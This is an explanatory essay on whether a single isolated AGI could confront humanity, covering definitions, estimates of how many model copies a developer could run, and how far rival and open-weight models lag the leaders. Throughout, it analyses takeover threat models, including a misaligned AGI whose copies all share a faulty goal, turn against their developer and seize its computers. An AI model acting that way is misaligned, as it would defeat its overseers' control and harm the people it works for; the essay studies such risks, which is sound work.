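# Is a Single, Isolated AGI a Realistic Scenario?

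## What would it mean for an AGI to be alone?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can do, such as debugging software, reading a contract, or designing an experiment, without being rebuilt for each one. In many arguments that AI could end in catastrophe, a single misaligned AGI confronts a humanity that has only today's tools and institutions. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A common objection is that this confrontation will never happen, because by the time anyone can build an AGI, its developers, their rivals, and their governments will have a great deal of other AI.

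Counting AGIs is harder than it looks, but people on both sides of this dispute tend to talk about "the AGI" as if everyone knew how to do it. Some of their disagreement comes from this difficulty.

### The vocabulary

Researchers define AGI slightly differently. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define it as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, so a program that only plays Go doesn't qualify, however well it plays. In the DeepMind report, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

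The DeepMind test compares a machine with humans as of 2010 because people can do more as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, people who owned a superintelligence could match it at anything by asking it to do the work. The date is useful in a definition, but in a forecast of a conflict it leaves out the point in dispute, which is what technology the AGI's opponents would have. They would have the technology of their own day, so a machine could pass the test and still face opponents with machines nearly as good.

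Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Power is what an actor can bring about in the world with all its resources, including AI. A brilliant chemist without a laboratory has capability but little power. Katja Grace (2014) makes the same distinction for AI in *Superintelligence 7*, a post summarising a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She notes that all the instances of one program could together outperform the rest of humanity, and the program could still have no strategic advantage, because different parties control different instances. She calls this the usual outcome for a new technology.

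A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority over everyone else to take control of the world. Readers of Grace's summary argued over whether the United States had one in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. One thought a first strike with a few bombs, followed by quick resupply, would have been enough. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to do so.

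In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of people and organisations with their own aims, as a liberal state does, and it can form without conquest, for instance if everyone comes to accept the same values.

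An outcome is unipolar if one actor dominates and multipolar if several actors of comparable power coexist. In the multipolar Europe of 1910, each great power could have overrun much of the world, but the others kept it in check.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. It might last days or decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows for a slow takeoff, which would give states and societies time to adapt. The length of takeoff affects how much a lead matters, where a lead is the time by which the most advanced project is ahead of the next. A rival six months behind would miss a week-long takeoff entirely but would be almost level during one that lasted ten years.

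### Four ways to count to one

"A single AGI" can mean at least four things.

- One running copy: a program at work on some set of chips, with its own memory of what it has been doing.
- One trained model: the file of numbers that training produced, from which its owner can start as many copies as the hardware allows.
- One project: a company, laboratory or state programme, which may own several models.
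- One bloc: a set of AIs, perhaps from different developers, that act together.

Writers frequently switch between these meanings, often without harm. Genewein and colleagues state that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, and they set a high threshold for superintelligence partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) raised the same problem in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected intelligent machines to communicate so much faster than a human committee that they could act as one. He wrote that if the links were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one ...". He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would confer and presumably decide to connect themselves into one.

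So a scenario can be single on one count and plural on another:

| Scenario | Copies | Models | Projects | Blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory starts its first AGI for a test; nobody else has one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One company sells its model to banks, hospitals and armies, each with its own aims | millions | 1 | 1 | many |
| All copies of one misaligned model work together against their developer | millions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
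| An American and a Russian machine link up, as Good imagined | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Five companies run comparable models for competing customers | millions | 5 | 5 | several |

The company with many customers and the company whose copies have turned on it look the same in every column but the last. They have the same hardware and the same file, and perhaps the same number of copies. But the AI's power is spread over much of society in the first case and is all on one side in the second. We can't distinguish the two cases by counting copies, models or projects.

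For this reason, it is better to define a lone AGI by power than by number. An AGI is alone if no developer, rival or government has AI or other means of comparable strength while it exists. Under this definition, a million cooperating copies can be alone, but a single copy is not alone if it has a strong competitor. Nobody may be able to tell whether an AGI is alone, because projects keep secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power.

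A lone AGI is also different from a singleton, which is a lasting world order that could form by treaty or merger even in a world with many AGIs. Other AGIs may appear before a lone AGI is strong enough to take advantage of being alone.

### Where the picture comes from

The usual starting point is a later paper by the same statistician, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile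 enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit.

The argument concerns only the "first" machine and leaves out a second team, because if one machine designs all its successors quickly, whoever comes second is irrelevant. But Good had thought about rivals. His 1962 essay describes both American and Russian machines. The single machine was partly a policy proposal for him, since in the same essay he wanted there to be eventually only one, under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

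Bostrom hypothesized that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thought this more likely true than not. His reasons included the long trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and the possibility that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. His 2014 book then considered whether a single project might get that far ahead even with competitors. In Grace's summary, leading projects in historical technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom argued that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

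In Bostrom's book, the lone superintelligence is the conclusion of an argument about speed, but other works often simply assume it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which studies when an AGI would have an incentive to seize power, mostly analyses one AGI facing one unified human authority. It treats several AGIs and divided humans as an extension, and remarks that playing AGIs off against each other is difficult to formalise. That difficulty is a fair reason to begin with the simple case, but it isn't evidence that the simple case will occur.

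Opinion is still split between two futures, which some writers call AI "monotheism" and AI "polytheism". In the monotheistic future, one AGI ends up in control of everything. In the polytheistic one, many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time, either as a handful of giants or as a vast population that trades and competes. The two futures call for nearly opposite strategies. Under monotheism, the values of one system determine the future, so developers have one chance to get them right, and it matters a great deal who builds AGI first. A project that finishes a few months late under polytheism only loses some market share, and people can learn from the faults of the first AGI when they build the next. But competition among AIs might gradually favour the ones that care least about people. Both labels describe the long-run outcome, so someone could expect a polytheistic future and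 still worry about a short monotheistic period at the start.

### The objection, step by step

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this argument in a guest section of Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technique is good enough to outweigh the difference in size, and the group normally earns more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader replied that taking over doesn't require half the world economy, since overpowering the armies might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. These figures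 depend on the budget, so a project that spends a hundred times as much needs a hundredth of the jump.

Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) opens by paraphrasing the objection, familiar by then, that progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, that trade and theft will share it out, and that coalitions will form against any front-runner. Kokotajlo disagreed, and gave a chance of 30% or more that a single project or a single AI could still gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom, argued that to gain control of the world, one AI would have to be better than the vast majority of humans and other AIs, and that this is extremely unlikely given the gains from specialisation.

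Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever can build one AGI can run more than one.
2. Weaker AI came before the AGI and has already strengthened the people who own it.
3. Other companies and governments have similar inputs (chips, data, researchers, published ideas) and reach the same level soon afterwards.
4. So an AGI that turned against people would meet a much stronger world than today's.
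5. So arguments that set one AGI against today's humanity overstate its chances.

One premise can be false while the others are true. If rivals turned out to be years behind, the developer would still have its copies, and much of the world would still have the earlier, weaker systems, perhaps already at work on its computer defences. What counts as "soon" depends on how fast AI improves. Three months is soon if the improvement takes a decade, but much too late if it takes a weekend. The conclusion is also only comparative, since a stronger world might still lose.

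The larger gap is between the first three steps and the fourth. If the first three are true, people will own a lot of AI, but the fourth step also requires that AI to be on their side. The argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that power held through AI really belongs to the people who hold it.

Copies of an AGI, unlike tanks, could turn against the company that runs them. A prince who hires mercenaries takes a similar risk, because if they follow their own captain instead of him, he would have been better off without them. If the model does what its developer intends, a single stray copy among a million is vastly outnumbered by loyal ones. But all the copies may share the fault if the model is misaligned, in which case making more of them has multiplied the threat.

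Rival AGIs from other developers might not share that fault, so they are a more promising check. But according to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, one AGI that sees a benefit in takeover can be enough to set off an arms race or a confrontation that draws in the others.

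## Can a developer have only one AGI?

The objection's first premise is that whoever can build one AGI can run more than one. This is close to certain if AGI resembles today's AI. A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying it costs almost nothing. Running the copies takes expensive computers, but the developer already has access to many of them because it needed them for training.

### From training to copies

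A developer trains a language model by passing a huge amount of text through it and adjusting the model's numbers along the way. Running the finished model, called inference, processes only the task at hand and doesn't change those numbers. Both use floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, so we can express the two amounts of computation as a ratio.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, did this in 2022 to estimate how many human-level AIs their developer could run:

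copy-years = training computation ÷ (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

A copy-year is one copy running for one year. Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much compute a human-level AI would need, partly by comparing it with biological brains. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each running copy. Over the roughly 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, one copy would use about 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the training compute by that gives roughly 317 million copy-years, which he described as several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

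The formula gives an amount of work, but the number of copies that can run at once also depends on how fast the computers are. If the training took them a year, they could run 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, a common length for real training runs, they could run about 1.2 billion.

Karnofsky assumed that running an AGI takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, which raises the number of copies. He also assumed far less training compute than she did, which lowers it, because he wanted a scenario in which human-level AI arrives by about 2036. With Cotra's central values for both (10³⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for running), the result is about 3 trillion copy-years. The more compute an AGI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run, because the developer needs more computers for training and can then run copies on them.

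One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training, perhaps on rented computers, and have nothing left to run the result. Karnofsky replied that a project that had just proved transformative could probably raise the same sum again. This is plausible, although there might still be a short period with few copies.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same method to an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates, describes his calculation. A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days requires computers that perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. GPT-4 needs about 10¹² FLOP to produce a token, a piece of text averaging three quarters of a word, so those computers could produce 3 million tokens per second. Davidson counted 10 tokens per second as one worker, which means OpenAI could already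 have run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, although the model was far from being an AGI.

### What a company could run now

More recent estimates start from the computers that a company uses to serve its customers. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put the figure at about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converted tokens into workers in two ways:

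- People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI had 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI had between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

The 7 million figure is a compromise between the two. It covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. The interval is also so wide that the middle figure isn't very reliable, but the lower bound is enough here, since 400,000 is far more than one.

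The hardware has grown quickly since then. Capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of memory chips to estimate that the AI hardware produced worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models. Working day and night, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

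No single developer has all that hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. It estimates that all the world's AI hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents based on the best models. A developer with a tenth of that hardware could therefore run roughly 3 to 17 million, if it stopped training new models and used all its hardware to run agents.

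### An AGI that is expensive to run

A weak point of these estimates is the amount of computation needed to run one copy. Karnofsky based his figure on a guess about brains, and the later figures are for models that aren't AGIs. The first AGI might need far more computation for each task.

Developers can improve an AI by training a bigger model, or by letting the model compute for longer on each task, for instance by writing out and checking long chains of reasoning. The choice affects how many copies of the model a developer can run at once, as the philosopher Toby Ord explained in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A developer that relies on bigger training runs ends up with many computers and a model that needs fairly little computing power to run. If it relies on longer computation instead, and each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same computers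 can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

A developer in a hurry might well accept this. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in computation per task improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. A hundredfold increase per task is then worth a training run about 25 times as large, which would have taken two years of growth at the pace of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI has gone much further, demonstrating its o3 model with 10,000 times the computation per task that its smallest reasoning model used.

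The table applies both factors to the estimates above. The starting figures already include different amounts of reasoning per task, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

| Starting estimate | Copies | If each needs 100 times as much | If each needs 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level AI, for a year | 317 million | 3.2 million | 32,000 |
| OpenAI's digital workers in 2025 | 7 million | 70,000 | 700 |
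| GPT-4 on the computers that trained it | 300,000 | 3,000 | 30 |

Seven hundred AGIs would add little to a developer that already employs thousands of skilled people. They might also cost more than human workers, in which case the developer couldn't use profits from the AGIs to rent computers for more of them. Ord saw an advantage in having so few, because researchers could study them and show them to world leaders before AGI transformed society. The shortage of computers would also hold back a misaligned AGI, which would have the same trouble running more copies of itself.

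A developer probably wouldn't have only one AGI for long. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. If that rate held for AGI, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in under two years, and a 10,000-fold one in under four.

A developer can also use an expensive system to train a cheaper one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. It chose its moves with a slow search through possible continuations. Its developers trained the underlying model to predict the results of that search without performing it, then repeated the process with the improved model. If an AGI were too expensive to copy, its developer could use it to train one that was cheap enough to copy.

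However, customers will compete with the developer for the same computers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimated that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold per year, plausibly faster than supply. A developer that runs millions of copies of its AGI for its own use therefore has to turn away paying work.

Ord's argument makes a small initial population quite believable, but it doesn't show that there would be only one copy. A single copy would fully occupy Karnofsky's computers only if it used 317 million times as much computation as he assumed. A developer might still start just one for a test, but that would be the developer's choice, and the copy would be alone only until someone started another.

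### Predecessors, siblings and money

The developer of the first AGI will also have cheaper models from the same research and the model it released some months earlier, which may be nearly as good. When OpenAI demonstrated o3, it already had o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a good deal about what such predecessors do for their owner. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Claude wrote 80% of the company's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The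 engineer in charge thought that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

Claude also does research. In one experiment, agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The people worked far fewer hours, so the result shows that AI labour is cheap and plentiful more than it shows that it is skilled. Stronger evidence of skill comes from a test of judgement, in which Anthropic checked whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. By September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

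The gain in speed is smaller than one would expect from these numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Six agent hours for every human hour had therefore less than doubled the speed of research. One reason is that people have to check the work. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The agents also still fall short of good employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work tasks, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for staff, according to its *Our latest work*.

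An AGI would end the shortage of skilled workers, but organising so many of them might still be difficult. A manager who received a million capable employees would first have to work out what each should do. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of how much power the developer gains.

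Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and it made a profit on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year. It had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to a regulatory filing reported in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure had grown from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, and was increasing fourfold per year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

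Christiano's argument that no small team could outcompete the world assumed a budget of $1 billion. At $40 billion, the productivity jump he thought such a team would need falls from 10,000-fold to about 250-fold. The developer's wealth supports the objection because an AGI would face a rich, well-equipped owner, but it also weakens the objection because most of the money buys computers, which an AGI would have if it took control of its owner.

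### Reasons to build more than one model

A developer could own millions of AIs and still have only one kind of AGI. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives a reason to build several kinds. It argues that difficult intellectual breakthroughs are more likely to come from a diverse group of AIs than from a single superintelligent one, for the same reasons that science does better with many approaches than with one brilliant researcher.

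Singer and Garzino Demo expected three benefits from a diverse group. It searches more widely, because one method may make progress where another gets stuck. It is also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades most researchers believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, after an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and only a few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation that turned out to be correct. Finally, a group can pursue aims that conflict within one mind, with some members cautious and others speculative. Singer and Garzino Demo thought AIs would get these benefits more easily than people do, because differences in training don't cause personal friction.

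Experiments with current models partly support this. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding more identical agents brought diminishing returns, and that two agents with different models and assigned personas did better than 16 identical ones.

Other results are less encouraging for mixed teams. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes debates among teams of ten small models, in which mixed teams did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On one set of arithmetic problems, a mixture of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7%, while Qwen models alone scored 58.8%. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams coordinated worse than same-model teams, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, though most did better on the basic tasks.

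*The Interaction Tax* (2026) offers a possible explanation. No single model in that study could solve every task, so a mixed team had more to draw on. It lost that advantage when its members showed each other complete solutions, because they quickly converged. Mixed teams still did well when a mistake was easy to locate. On a problem about packing items under a weight limit, they found valid answers in 10 of 10 attempts, while same-model teams did so in 2 of 10. On a problem about choosing numbers with no three evenly spaced, where a mistake is hard to locate, mixed teams succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts and same-model teams in 6 of 10.

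A developer therefore has some reason, though not an overwhelming one, to build several different models. Singer and Garzino Demo complained that the industry is organised around building one maximally powerful model at a time, and recommended a change of course. A developer can get two of the three kinds of diversity they describe from a single model, by adding randomness to its answers or by assigning its copies different perspectives. The third and deepest kind requires different training data or a different design.

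### One flaw, many copies

That deepest kind also matters most for safety. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of a model whose training data has a gap about some chemical interaction. If a user asks the model to criticise its own answer, the criticism will generally have the same gap.

Statisticians have a standard way to express how little such agreement is worth. If *N* advisers make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

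*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

As *N* grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a million advisers are worth two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth barely more than one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams of up to 30 AI agents on three sets of difficult questions. No team built from one family of models, whatever its size, was worth as much as two independent agents. Mixing three families raised the limit, but it stayed below three independent agents.

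Those experiments measured knowledge and arithmetic, and their results may not carry over to loyalty. But training puts a model's goals into the same file as its knowledge, so a developer that copies the file also copies any fault in the goals. The copies may behave differently if they have different instructions and experiences, and a shared fault doesn't settle whether they would act together against their owner. Still, the developer can't count on one copy to catch a fault that they all have.

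Predecessors and siblings are better sources of evidence, but they aren't fully independent, because a developer often trains them on much of the same data with similar methods. If the developer trains a low-compute AGI to imitate a high-compute one, as with AlphaGo Zero, the low-compute AGI may learn the other's faults along with its skills.

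## How soon do rivals reach the same level?

The objection also assumes that other companies and governments will match the first AGI soon after it appears. The record so far mostly supports this. In 2026, the strongest models from different developers were usually a few months apart. But the record covers only AI that falls short of AGI, and the size of the lag depends a lot on how it is measured. For example, 2026 estimates of how far freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones range from about three to ten months.

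### What a lag measures

Most estimates look backward. An analyst takes a follower's new model, finds the first date on which a leader's model scored at least as well on the same tests, and subtracts:

lag = release date of the follower's model − date when a leader first reached the same score

For a lone AGI, the forward-looking lag is more important because it is how long the leader would stay alone: the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that estimating this lag requires a forecast, with assumptions about computing power, talent, and how much new AI speeds up its owner's research.

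How far a rival trails the leader can differ greatly from how long it needs to catch up. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long GLM's developer would need to gain the other nine points.

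### The top companies

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 and shows the best model each company had released by the end of April. The last column applies the formula above.

| Company | Best model | Release date | Score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
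| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | none |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 56 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 62 days |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 153 days |

Google has no lag in the table because its model had the highest score of any model when it came out, and it kept the lead for two weeks. On these scores, Google took the lead on 18 November 2025, OpenAI on 11 December, Google again on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI again on 5 March. By November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places, according to Epoch AI.

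The differences between the American companies' scores are smaller than the uncertainty in those scores. Epoch AI's range is 153 to 164 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so we can't be sure which model was better.

A single index can also hide a lead in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend at attacking computer systems. But Anthropic was not seven months ahead of OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models that month and found that GPT-5.5 had also made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen.

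### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone with enough computers can run it, including governments and companies that could not have trained it. The lag of open-weight models therefore roughly indicates how long a capability stays with the few companies that can build it.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the commercial leaders, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated these lags from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. Lags at release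 therefore make followers look closer than they are on an average day. They also vary between models, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with Kimi K3 at 95 days in 2026. Raschka counted only models that the public could use, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the US frontier at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. This measure is closer to real work than exam questions are, but it depends on which tasks METR chose. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the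 report as partly advocacy.

Epoch AI got a similar figure with a different method. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model (one whose developer doesn't release the weights) was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favors open-weight models, because it treats two models as level if the data can't clearly separate them. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

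Measured lags are longer on tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, so a model may score better on them than its general ability would predict. The difference may also be partly due to faulty set-ups at the outside services that private testers often use to run open-weight models, which would make those models look worse.

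Followers also seem to lag further behind on long tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI didn't tune the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In October 2026, the next version, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

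It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On AISI's tests, it narrowed from the six to ten months measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for all these years. A new benchmark separates the models of its time, but developers then improve their models' scores on it until every good model is near the maximum. After that, the scores no longer show which of the strong models are better. Cloutier and colleagues therefore split the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose separate benchmarks for each.

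One analysis found that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company discovers a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. With each new era, open-weight models took half as long to match the era's first closed model. But this trend rests on only three eras, and the choice of benchmarks was partly subjective. It also covers only the first closed model of each era, while the leaders keep releasing better ones, which may be why other measures don't show the same improvement. If the cycle is real, a lag measured late in one era is a poor guide to how long a leader will stay ahead after the next jump, and the first AGI might well come from a new method.

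### Chinese and American models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between countries overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the top of its index since 2023. Chinese models were on average seven months behind, ranging from four to 14 months. The newest Chinese models are closer than that average. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on Raschka's index.

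Some analysts measure the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the preceding year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A difference in scores has no fixed equivalent in months, and it can shrink just because the leading models already answer most of the questions correctly and have little room to improve.

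Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released ten weeks later, which rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. But a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still be behind at hacking. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, was six to seven months behind, which is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

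### How capability spreads

A follower can catch up without any contact with the leader, because two teams with similar chips, data and published methods may make the same discovery. The cryptography case below is a recent example.

Knowing that something is possible also helps rivals catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and published little about how it worked. DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, the others know that the effort is worthwhile.

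Rivals catch up even faster when a developer publishes its work, especially if it publishes the model itself. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per affected release. Anyone who downloads the model can try the same.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025, after releasing a disappointing set of models. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, scored 131 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was only about four points behind the top model. Meta also had enormous computing power, so the hiring may explain only part of the recovery. Staff moves often help the leading companies more, because they can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with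 $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

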